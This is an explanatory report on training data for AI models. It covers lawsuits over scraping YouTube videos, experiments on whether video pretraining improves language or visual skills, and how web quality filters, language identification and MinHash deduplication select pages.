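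The experiments in *LAION-BVD* give mixed results. They involve a model that learns to match clips with captions, and an older YouTube collection called InternVid. Hochlehnert and colleagues reproduce results from InternVid's makers, in which a model trained on 10 million heavily filtered InternVid clips recognised 64.8 percent of the actions in Kinetics. A model trained on 10 million ordinary clips recognised 56.7 percent, and training on 50 million raised that only to 57.2, so filtering helped more than using five times as much data did.

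Yet when Hochlehnert and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 10 million of their own lightly pruned clips, it averaged 62.3 across several tests, compared with 60.2 for the model trained on the filtered InternVid set. The two collections differ in their videos and captioning software, so this doesn't show that filtering is unnecessary. A newer captioning model may have described the clips better.

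### The scraping lawsuits

YouTube's terms forbid automated access to its videos, and creators have begun to sue companies that trained on them. One of the first, David Millette, sued NVIDIA in August 2024 over the training data for its Cosmos video model. He alleged unjust enrichment and unfair competition, as Cole (2024) reports in *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation*.

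The main wave of cases uses a different law, section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channel, has brought nearly identical suits under this section against Apple, Amazon, NVIDIA, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA anti-circumvention cases* (2026). It has also sued Snap under the same section. The claims concern how a company obtained the video files, so a court could decide them without ruling on whether training a model on those files infringes copyright.

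The Act treats access and copying differently, which is a problem for the creators. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026), a law firm's note on a related case, explains that the Act bans trafficking in tools that defeat either access controls or copy controls, but bans *using* such tools only against access controls. If YouTube's protections only prevent copying, a company that evaded them to download videos hasn't broken this part of the law.

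Apple argues that any measures against downloading don't control access, because anyone can watch the videos. It told the court there is "No password. No payment. No lock. No key", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels* (2026). The creators answer that YouTube gives the public access only to a stream, not to the underlying file. Its servers deliver a video in segments, in response to requests that carry authorising codes, and YouTube's player reassembles them.

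So far, judges have let the creators' version go forward:

- **Snap:** Judge Andre Birotte Jr. ruled in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
- **ByteDance:** A California judge ruled in October that the creators had plausibly alleged both harm and the circumvention of at least some of YouTube's protections, as Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports.
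- **Apple:** Judge Richard Seeborg ruled a week later, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).
- **Runway:** A New York judge refused to dismiss a similar class action against this maker of video generators, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

Record companies got the same result in April against Udio, a music generator that they accuse of copying songs from YouTube. But in a case over scraped text, the court dismissed a circumvention claim against OpenAI by the publisher Ziff Davis, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website asks crawlers to stay away. The file does not stop a crawler that ignores it, whereas YouTube's system at least makes downloading harder.

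The rulings against Snap, ByteDance, Apple and Runway were on motions to dismiss, so they don't decide whether the companies broke the law. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The creators still have to prove how each company got the videos and that YouTube's measures control access in the legal sense. A hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is scheduled for 17 December 2026.

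## Does training on video make language models more capable?

Training on video could improve a model's visual skills, such as answering questions about a clip, generating footage or predicting what a scene will look like a second later. It could also improve the model's language and reasoning, so that it solves more written mathematics problems or predicts web text more accurately. Video can substitute for scarce text only if it improves language. So far, there is good evidence that visual data improves visual skills, but little evidence that it improves anything else.

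### Training on text and video from the start

Many models that process images start out as finished language models, so it is hard to tell which abilities came from the visual data and which they already had. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained their models from scratch instead. They took the text from the DCLM web corpus and the video from YouTube and some smaller research collections.

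The models learned from text in the usual way. For video, a separate vision model turned one frame from each second into 256 visual tokens, each a list of numbers. The models learned to remove random noise added to these numbers, using the earlier frames as a guide. Some of each model's 2.3 billion parameters processed both text and visual tokens, while others processed only one kind, so each token used about 1.5 billion parameters.

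Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text alone, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images or a mixture. They then measured the models' perplexity on web text they had kept out of training and on Notes, an in-house collection that is less like the training text.

The model trained with raw video predicted the web text slightly better than the text-only model, but predicted Notes slightly worse. The model trained with captioned images had the worst perplexity of all.

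Tong and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the words in the captions rather than the pictures. Captions read differently from ordinary web pages, and training on billions of them may shift a model's predictions towards caption style. In a comparison of three sets of captions, the sets that differed more from web text did more harm. Raw video contains no captions, so it can't cause this problem.

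The result is weak evidence for replacing text with video. The model trained with video processed twice as many tokens as the text-only model, which takes roughly twice the compute. The experiment didn't test using the extra compute to train on another 520 billion tokens of text instead.

The small improvement on web text may not be reliable either. In a separate set of runs, perplexity was 13.3 with visual data and 13.6 without. With a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, perplexity was instead higher with visual data, at 12.3 compared with 12.0 without.

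The benefit for visual skills was clearer. After further training on questions about images, models whose pretraining included visual data outperformed those pretrained only on text. In a smaller test, Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of image questions. They trained others on 20 billion tokens of image questions plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All the models trained on a mix outperformed the one trained only on image questions. Unlabeled video therefore helped, but so did text, which suggests that part of the benefit came from variety.

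### Predicting physical scenes

Video had its most distinctive effect on predicting what a moving camera will see. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict the next view from a robot's camera, given four frames and a movement written as text. In the test, the model also received a picture of a destination. Planning software proposed 120 routes, the model predicted the view at the end of each, and the software averaged the five routes whose predicted final views looked most like the picture.

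Doubling the robot footage from 50 billion to 100 billion tokens moderately reduced the navigation error. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video instead reduced the error more than adding robot footage, captioned images or text did. In another set of runs, increasing robot footage beyond about 1 percent of the training data brought almost no further gain. The models seem to have learned from ordinary video how a view changes as the camera moves. However, each planned route lasted only two seconds, so the test provides little evidence about longer chains of events.

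Visual data may also have to grow faster than text as models improve. Tong and colleagues trained models of many sizes at several fixed compute budgets, found the best size for each budget, and fitted a power law:

best number of tokens ∝ compute^b

The best amount of training data grows as compute to the power of 0.53 for text and 0.63 for visual data. With 100 times the compute, that amount grows about 11-fold for text and about 18-fold for visual data. The rest of the compute goes into a larger model, which helps with text more than with vision.

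This is awkward for a developer because a single model can have only one size. If that size is chosen to suit the text, the visual data needed for each token of text grows with the model. It is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion. A mixture-of-experts design brought the exponents closer together, to 0.59 for text and 0.64 for visual data.

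These multiples are long extrapolations, and another team got a different result. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports 268 training experiments with mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio. The fitted exponent was 0.50 for both text and visual data, so the two grow at the same rate. Both teams measured visual loss on captioned images instead of video. They converted images into tokens differently, which may explain the disagreement.

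Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how useful it is to repeat visual data, with the same kind of formula that Muennighoff and colleagues used for text. The constant R*, which was about 15 for text, was only 1.0 for images:

| Pass over the same images | Value compared with fresh images |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 63% |
| 3rd | 23% |
| 5th | 3% |

By this estimate, repeating a set of images can never make it worth more than twice as many new images. Part of the drop may come from the mixture-of-experts design, which other researchers have found to overfit faster on repeated data. If video behaves the same way, developers have more reason to collect new footage to improve visual skills than to collect new text to improve language. However, in the one experiment that added raw video to an existing language model, more footage soon stopped helping.

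### Adding video to an existing language model

The experiment in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had four steps:

1. A vision model turned each frame of the 7 million YouTube clips into a grid of roughly 576 visual tokens.
2. The software laid out each clip as one long sequence, row by row and frame by frame.
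3. Qwen learned to predict each next visual token from the ones before it. The training software scored a prediction by how closely its numbers matched the pattern of the real ones. The model saw no captions and no other text.
4. The researchers trained this model and an untouched copy of Qwen on the same questions and instructions about 3.9 million images, so that both could answer questions about pictures.

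The two models therefore differed only in whether they had trained on video.

| Average score, percent | Original Qwen | Image instructions only | Video, then image instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four video tests | not tested | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Ten image tests | not tested | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Fourteen text tests | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| School mathematics (one of the fourteen) | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |

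Compared with an otherwise identical model trained without video, the model trained on video scored an average of 2.9 points higher on the video tests and 5.1 points higher on the image tests, and all fourteen of those scores rose. On the text tests the gain was only 0.9 points, and both models did worse than the original Qwen. Most of the loss was in mathematics and multi-step reasoning, and it came from the image instructions, which included no text-only examples. The model trained on video lost less of its mathematical ability than the other model did, but it still solved far fewer problems than the original.

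Even that smaller loss may be partly luck. The model with video led by 5.5 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, but two rounds of instruction training from the same starting model had produced scores 11.7 points apart.

The visual gains came early in training. After 19.5 billion of the 64.4 billion tokens (30 percent), the image average had risen by 4.9 points and the video average by 3.1. The other 45 billion tokens changed each average by less than half a point. If the model had been steadily learning about the world from the footage, its scores should have kept rising.

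The pattern of gains also suggests that the model learned something fairly basic. It improved most on charts (8.2 points) and scanned documents (6.4 points), which most YouTube clips don't show. It gained only 1.5 points on the test that focuses on timing and the order of events. The untouched copy of Qwen wasn't trained on visual tokens until the instruction training, so the video may mainly have helped the other model by training it to read them earlier. Still images might have done the same. The researchers acknowledge that they would have to train on clips with shuffled frames to find out whether the order of events mattered.

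*Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that models can answer about half the questions in widely used video tests from the text alone. A language model that has never seen an image gets 39 to 45 percent right on average. If the four tests in the Qwen experiment have the same weakness, a score of around 50 percent may depend little on watching the clip.

The researchers also trained a version of Qwen to predict a written caption of the next frame instead of its visual tokens. This version did about as well on video and images as the one that predicted visual tokens, but 1.5 points worse on text, so captioning the footage brought no benefit at this stage.

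### Removing the pictures

A fairer test of whether visual content improves a model's language ability removes the pictures and keeps all the words the same. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with still images in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models at six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. One model in each pair was trained with the images, and the other with the same captions and documents in the same order but with blank padding in place of every image.

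The loss on ordinary text differed by about 0.1 percent at most, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. Scores on 15 tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning were also close. At these sizes, the pictures made almost no difference to general language ability.

Training on images did help with spatial reasoning, even when the questions contained only text. In the largest pair of models, which used 3 billion parameters for each token, the model trained with images answered 44.3 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 39.9 percent for the model trained without them. The most consistent gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning moves. In Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the model has to write out every move to rearrange a stack of blocks, training with images raised the share of problems solved from 21.0 to 27.6 percent.

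This is the best evidence that training on visual data can improve a model's reasoning about text. But the gap was only about 1.2 points in the two next-largest pairs of models, and at one size the model trained without images did as well or better. The gains in geometry and everyday physics were also inconsistent.

Other studies find that visual data slightly harms language ability or leaves it unchanged. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that adding 100 billion visual tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. Their visual data included captions, whose style may account for some of the harm, as Tong and colleagues found.

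Two studies examine models that learned language before being trained on any images. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) finds that text loss barely changes during further training on images, while the image losses fall substantially. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) predicts that text loss rises as the losses on captions and illustrated documents fall.

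### The cost in compute

Visual tokens use compute that a developer could have spent on text. In an earlier study, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated how much more compute a model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model when its training data also includes images:

| Image-and-caption tokens per 10 text tokens | Extra compute for the same text loss |
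|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 16.9% |

If the text-only model takes 100 units of compute, the mixed model, with three image-and-caption tokens for every ten text tokens, takes about 117. Adding the images and captions reduces the compute used for text from 100 units to 90, but training on them takes another 27.

The images probably didn't produce that saving. In *More Than Seeing*, the same team used the same proportions, and blanking out the images left the text loss unchanged. So the saving must have come mainly from the words in the captions and illustrated documents, which silent video doesn't have.

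The estimates also assume that the developer chooses the best model size for each mixture. If the model size and the amount of text stay fixed, adding three tokens for every ten of text takes 30 percent more compute. A corpus that is half text and half video, like the one Tong and colleagues used, takes about twice the compute of the text alone.

Adding video to a finished model takes much less compute. The Qwen experiment took about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual formula, excluding the vision model, and nearly all the gains came in the first 30 percent of training. A developer who wants a small language model to understand images better can therefore get much of the benefit from a modest amount of footage.

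### Where scraped video is needed

Video generators need footage, because neither text nor photographs show how things move. Text may not help much even with still pictures. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) finds that a model was no better at generating images when it started from a language model trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. But Tong and colleagues had earlier found that adding text improved image generation, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that text helped models understand images but hindered generating them. The models in all three studies still had to learn from images.

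Footage also helps with visual understanding and, in the navigation test, with physical prediction. But raw frames can't teach everything about how pictures relate to words. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) tested this with handwritten and spoken digits. In one task, the model had to add a handwritten digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum. It learned this only from examples that paired the image with the sound. Separate images and recordings helped with tasks that needed only one of them, but only after the model had seen enough paired examples.

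The mechanic's video about truing a wheel is a paired example of this kind. The raw-video training in both experiments used the frames without the soundtrack, so training on frames and speech together might still improve a model's language.

Training on images can improve written reasoning when the images are full of text. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained existing models further on scientific papers, either as extracted text or as images of the pages. Before this extra training, Qwen 3.5 scored 77.8 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. It scored 79.3 percent after training on page images and 76.2 percent after training on extracted text. The page images used about 20 billion tokens, compared with 80 billion for the text.

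The advantage of page images was largest for material rich in figures, equations and tables, which text extraction often garbles, and it disappeared for material that was mostly plain text. Page images seem to help by preserving written material that extraction loses. A recorded lecture with equations on a whiteboard might offer a similar benefit, but most platform video contains little material of this kind.

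No experiment has yet shown that scraped video improves general language and reasoning. Both experiments with raw video used models with at most about 1.7 billion active parameters per token, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to use. Larger models might gain more from video, as the largest pair in *More Than Seeing* did on spatial questions, or they might already have learned the same things from text. So far, experiments give developers no reason to scrape more video to improve a model's mathematics or coding.

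## How do quality filters decide which web pages to keep?

A filter for web text has to handle billions of pages, so it can use very little computation on each. Developers therefore start with the checks that need the least computation and run a trained quality classifier only on the pages that remain.

Mohri and colleagues applied several of these filters to a random sample of Common Crawl:

| Filter | Tokens left |
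|---|---|
| Common-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb recipe (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (the recipe, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

If the three single filters acted independently, they would together leave about 6 percent. The full recipe includes all three and still leaves 13 percent, so the filters must often remove the same pages.

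*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) introduced the filtering rules used to build RefinedWeb, a corpus for the Falcon models of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The rules were later reused for DCLM-Baseline.

### Addresses

The RefinedWeb pipeline first checks each page's address against a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, originally compiled for universities. Nearly all of them are adult sites, and only 390 are listed for hate or aggression.

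To find the list's mistakes, the team ran it on 832 million pages, and it blocked 0.73 percent of them. The researchers then manually checked every address that the list had matched more than 4,000 times, and found popular blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites among them. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they were large enough to make up a significant part of what it removed. If the guide to truing a bicycle wheel were on one of those blogs, the pipeline would have discarded it without checking its text.

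The pipeline also searches each page's address for suspicious words. Some words block a page even when they appear inside a longer word, while milder ones such as "webcam" block it only if at least two appear. The team kept short, ambiguous words such as "ass" off the strict list because they also occur in harmless words such as "massachusetts". For its older C4 corpus, Google checked the text of each page against a list of banned words, which tends to remove medical and legal pages.

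### Language

All the later filters work on extracted text, so their decisions depend on the extraction software. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the DCLM-Baseline pipeline on the output of three extractors. Of the pages that survived, 61 percent did so with only one extractor. Combining the surviving pages yielded up to 71 percent more tokens with no loss in benchmark scores. Many pages that a pipeline rejects are therefore good enough to train on, and fail only because of how the software extracted them.

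Most pipelines identify a page's language with fastText, a simple and very fast text classifier. It represents each word, and each short sequence of letters, as a list of numbers, then adds these lists up to represent the whole text (*OpenLID-v3*, 2026). It uses the sum to calculate a probability for each language. The RefinedWeb pipeline discards pages where no language scores at least 0.65. Such pages usually contain no real sentences. Of the remaining pages, it keeps only those in English.

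The typical mistake in language identification is to label text in a common language as text in a rare one. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports that fastText had a false-positive rate of about 2.7 in 100,000 on the paper's largest test. At that rate, a billion lines in other languages would add 27,000 wrong lines to a rare language's corpus, which may have fewer genuine lines than that. The same error rate hardly matters for English because it has so much genuine text.

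### Length, repetition and common words

The next rules measure simple features of the text, such as its length and its share of symbols. Many come from Gopher, an early DeepMind language model. The repetition rule splits a page into lines, paragraphs and short runs of words, and removes the page if too large a share of these are duplicates.

The common-word rule requires a page to contain at least two occurrences of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" or "with". Keyword lists usually fail it. The rule doesn't reliably identify English, since at least 22 percent of the tokens in the sample came from pages that passed it but failed the English filter. A page in another language can pass because it has an English cookie notice, or because a word such as "to" also exists in Polish and Danish.

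Choosing the thresholds used to be largely guesswork. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a more systematic method, which they used to build the FineWeb corpus at the company Hugging Face. They took two versions of the same 2013 crawl, one clearly worse than the other, and calculated more than 50 statistics for the pages in each. Where the two versions differed most, they set a threshold that would remove mainly the kind of page that was more common in the worse version. This produced 16 candidate rules. They trained small models on text filtered with each one and kept the three that raised benchmark scores most:

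- Remove a page if 12 percent or less of its lines end in punctuation.
- Remove a page if at least 10 percent of its characters are in duplicated lines.
- Remove a page if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together, the rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1 percent. They can also remove useful pages with an unusual layout. If the wheel guide consisted of short numbered steps without full stops, it would fail two of the three rules. C4's rules removed any page containing a curly bracket, which excluded most pages with computer code.

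Removing single lines loses less text than removing whole pages. The RefinedWeb pipeline deletes lines such as "3 likes" and discards the page only if the affected lines contain more than 5 percent of its words. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), BluBridge's report on its own pipeline, extends this approach. Address and language filtering, followed by deduplication, left 42.4 billion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them averaged 41.8 percent on nine benchmarks. Adding the usual whole-page rules cut the corpus to 23.4 billion tokens and raised the average to 44.2 percent. A version that did more of its filtering line by line and dropped C4's list of banned words kept 27.2 billion tokens and raised the average to 45.5 percent. The models had only 530 million parameters, so the advantage may not hold for larger ones.

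### Near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, but many pages are near copies of each other. Someone might repost the wheel guide with a new introduction, or thousands of sites might publish the same licence with a different company name. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so most pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash.

The software first breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. If the original guide and the repost contain 400 distinct runs between them and share 300, their similarity is 0.75.

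A hash function converts each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for that run. For each page, the software keeps only the smallest number. Every run in the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the pages' smallest numbers match only if the run with the smallest overall appears in both. The probability of a match is therefore *s*, or 0.75 for the two guides.

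One match is weak evidence, so the FineWeb pipeline repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the results into 14 bands of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one band. With *b* bands of *r* numbers each, the probability of this is:

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For the two guides, the probability that all 8 numbers in a given band match is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The probability that none of the 14 bands matches is 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the software detects the duplicate about 77 percent of the time. The RefinedWeb pipeline used 9,000 hash functions, in 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cut-off but takes much more computation:

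| Similarity of two pages | Detected with 14 bands of 8 | Detected with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | under 1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 99% | over 99% |

The software then groups the matches and keeps one page from each group at random. If page A matches page B and page B matches page C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C have little in common. The software can therefore remove a page that isn't a near-copy of the one it keeps.

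Deduplication can also remove too much. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated FineWeb across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest crawls, yet models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. For one 2013 crawl, they trained one model on the 10 percent that remained and another on the removed text, which they had deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text contained more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords, and the team used it as the "worse version" when setting its filter thresholds.

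A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online for years. The newer crawls had copies of them, so the software deleted them from the 2013 crawl and left the pages that had since disappeared. With only one copy of each page left in the whole corpus, a page that had been online for ten years had no more weight than short-lived spam. Deduplicating each crawl separately, which keeps one copy of a long-lived page per crawl, produced better models.

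Some developers now use the number of copies of a page as a sign of quality. The pipeline in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one page from each group of copies and records a weight that grows with the size of the group. Developers can use this weight to repeat widely copied pages during training. The pipeline caps the weight for very large groups, which are usually spam or standard notices.

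Small experiments can miss these effects because a small sample contains few of the copies. This may also be why the DCLM-Baseline recipe kept 2.1 percent of the 670-million-token sample that Mohri and colleagues used, but only 1.6 percent of the full pool.

### Quality classifiers

The rules remove obviously broken text, but they can't tell a clear explanation from a dull product description. To do that, developers train a classifier on positive examples, which are documents they consider good, and negative examples, which are usually random web pages. The classifier learns to give positive examples scores near 1 and negative examples scores near 0. It then scores every page in the corpus, and the developers keep the pages that score above a threshold.

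For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive. The positive examples were questions and instructions with answers written by language models, from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The team compared this choice with more traditional ones and tried several thresholds, training a 7-billion-parameter model each time. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing:

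| Positive examples | Pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | top 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | top 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | top 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | top 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | top 10% | 35.7 |

In a separate comparison using smaller models, fastText scored 30.2, while asking a language model whether each page would be useful scored 28.6. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most scored 26.1, less than the 27.5 with no quality filter.

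The threshold depends on rank, so the scores can be misleading. Gowtham and colleagues report that DCLM-Baseline accepts pages that score about 0.018 or more. A page can therefore rank in the top tenth even though the classifier gives it less than a 2 percent chance of being a positive example.

To build FineWeb-Edu, the FineWeb team asked the language model Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. They tried several cut-offs and chose 3, which gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and tests of everyday reasoning. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU hours, and 1.3 trillion tokens passed. Training small models on the filtered text raised their scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent, and on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent.

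Neither classifier checks whether a page is accurate, so a well-organised page of bad advice on wheel repair could score higher than a correct but badly written forum answer.

### Why the selected pages help

The usual explanation for these gains is that the classifier finds pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested this by training 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from the web. They measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and loss on the set of good examples.

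Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy, but for most sets of good examples the loss fell at first and then rose. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did. If the explanation were right, accuracy and loss should have improved together.

Their explanation is that an ideal classifier's score depends on a ratio:

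score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

A document's score is p(good) / (p(good) + p(web)), where p(good) is how common that kind of document is among the good examples and p(web) is how common it is on the web. If news reports make up 10 percent of the good examples and 5 percent of the web, their score is 10/15, or 0.67. If worked physics problems make up 1 percent of the good examples and 0.01 percent of the web, their score is 1/1.01, or 0.99. A strict threshold keeps the physics problems and discards the news reports, although the news reports are ten times as common among the good examples.

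The classifier therefore selects pages unlike most of the web and ignores the good examples that look like ordinary web pages. To check this, the researchers divided one set of good examples into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring. The highest-scoring group was also the most similar to the ARC-Easy questions.

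They also compared filtered text with the good examples as training data. The original set was too small to train a model on, so they used a classifier to select the best 20 percent of the web corpus as a new set of good examples. They then trained a second classifier on this set and used it to select the top 1 percent. A model trained on that 1 percent answered 53.8 percent of the benchmark questions correctly, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained on the new set of good examples. Because the new set was also filtered web text, the experiment doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than documents chosen by people.

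A further test used a stricter definition of quality, under which a model trained on cleaner text should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text does. This mostly held when the researchers dirtied text by scrambling the words in some documents, but not when a quality classifier ranked the pages. That suggests the classifier's score has more to do with style and subject than with how much a model can learn from a page.

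### Scoring groups of pages

A newer method uses a large language model's ratings directly, without training a small classifier to imitate them. Rating every page would cost too much, so Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, rate samples from groups of similar pages:

1. The software turns each page, or each part of a long page, into an embedding, as Meta's team did with video frames.
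2. The software sorts similar texts into groups, and those into larger groups, on six levels.
3. Starting with the largest groups, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rates 100 texts from each group from 0 to 5.
4. With the general-purpose prompt, an average of at least 3 marks the whole group as good, and an average of 1 or less marks it as bad.
5. If the average lies in between, the software moves down to the smaller groups within that group and repeats the process.

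Gemini had to rate less than 10 percent of the texts. The weakness is that most pages get their group's rating instead of their own. If the wheel guide were grouped with hundreds of bicycle-shop adverts, the filter would probably discard it with them.

The team trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, selected from FineWeb, C4 or the Pile. Filtering improved average benchmark scores by 1 to 5 percent over random selection. C4 has only 173 billion tokens, so the filter must have removed almost none of it unless the models trained on some of the text more than once.

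The new method did better than the FineWeb-Edu classifier for the two smaller models and about equally well for the largest. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive, because different language models had supplied the ratings. The gains varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Change with group ratings, general prompt | Change with FineWeb-Edu classifier |
|---|---|---|
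| ARC (school science) | +10.3% | +11.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +10.7% | +1.1% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | +3.9% | −0.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | +3.8% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | +1.5% | −0.6% |

### Resemblance to the benchmarks

The FineWeb-Edu classifier selects pages suitable for teaching schoolchildren, and in these experiments almost all its benefit was on a school science test. A filter can raise a benchmark score by selecting text that resembles the benchmark, without making the model better at much else.

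The pages a filter keeps sometimes include benchmark questions, because people post exam questions online. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 web pages and scored everything with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier ranked every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in the top 5 percent. Keeping only that top 5 percent would make such leaked questions about 20 times as common in the corpus. The classifier probably ranked them highly because its positive examples were also short questions with clear answers.

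Leaked answers don't seem to explain the gains, however. Li and colleagues removed the passages in DCLM-Baseline that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, then trained a new model. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 percent on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 percent on HellaSwag. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared training corpora with twelve benchmarks. For nine of them, fewer than 0.3 percent of the questions matched. The other three, including MMLU, overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu, but the matches were shared encyclopedia-style passages, not answers.

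Similar style and subject matter can raise scores without any leak. Godey and colleagues trained their own classifier on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, and it didn't rank the hidden questions unusually high. Their models scored below most rivals on benchmarks, possibly in part because of their training settings, but a language model comparing writing samples tended to choose theirs.

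Some developers deliberately select pages that resemble benchmark questions. One of the two classifiers in the FLUX pipeline was trained on web pages most similar to practice questions from nine benchmarks, and Gowtham and colleagues then evaluated the pipeline on the same benchmarks. This approach is reasonable if the benchmarks represent the model's intended use, but it makes the scores poor evidence of general improvement.

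A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted scientific papers better than one trained on ordinary FineWeb (perplexity of 23.4 against 32.3, where lower is better), but it predicted Reddit posts worse (29.9 against 23.8). This happened because FineWeb-Edu's classifier favoured pages on education and history over pages on business, entertainment and travel.

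## When does pruning help a model, and when does it hold it back?

Pruning helps most when a developer has far more text than it has the computing power to train on. The model then trains on only a fixed number of tokens, so every page of spam takes the place of a more useful page.

With a larger budget, the developer can eventually train on all the good pages and must use any remaining compute to repeat them or add worse ones. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, reported that aggressive filtering could lower a language model's scores on a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that filters measure quality only approximately, so a very strict threshold selects for the filter's mistakes. Later researchers found that aggressive filtering can also hurt because a small set of good data becomes less useful the more often a model trains on it.

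### How good data loses its value

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this in models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl and used a popular filter to keep the 10 percent whose captions best matched their images. They then trained models of the same size on the filtered and unfiltered sets and averaged each model's accuracy over 18 tasks.

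After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered set had 7.5 percent higher average accuracy than the model trained on the unfiltered set. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on the unfiltered set was better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had processed each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the other model.

To model this, Goyal and colleagues sorted the pairs into tiers by quality and gave each tier a value that shrinks with repetition:

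value after k repeats = starting value × (1/2)^(k/τ)

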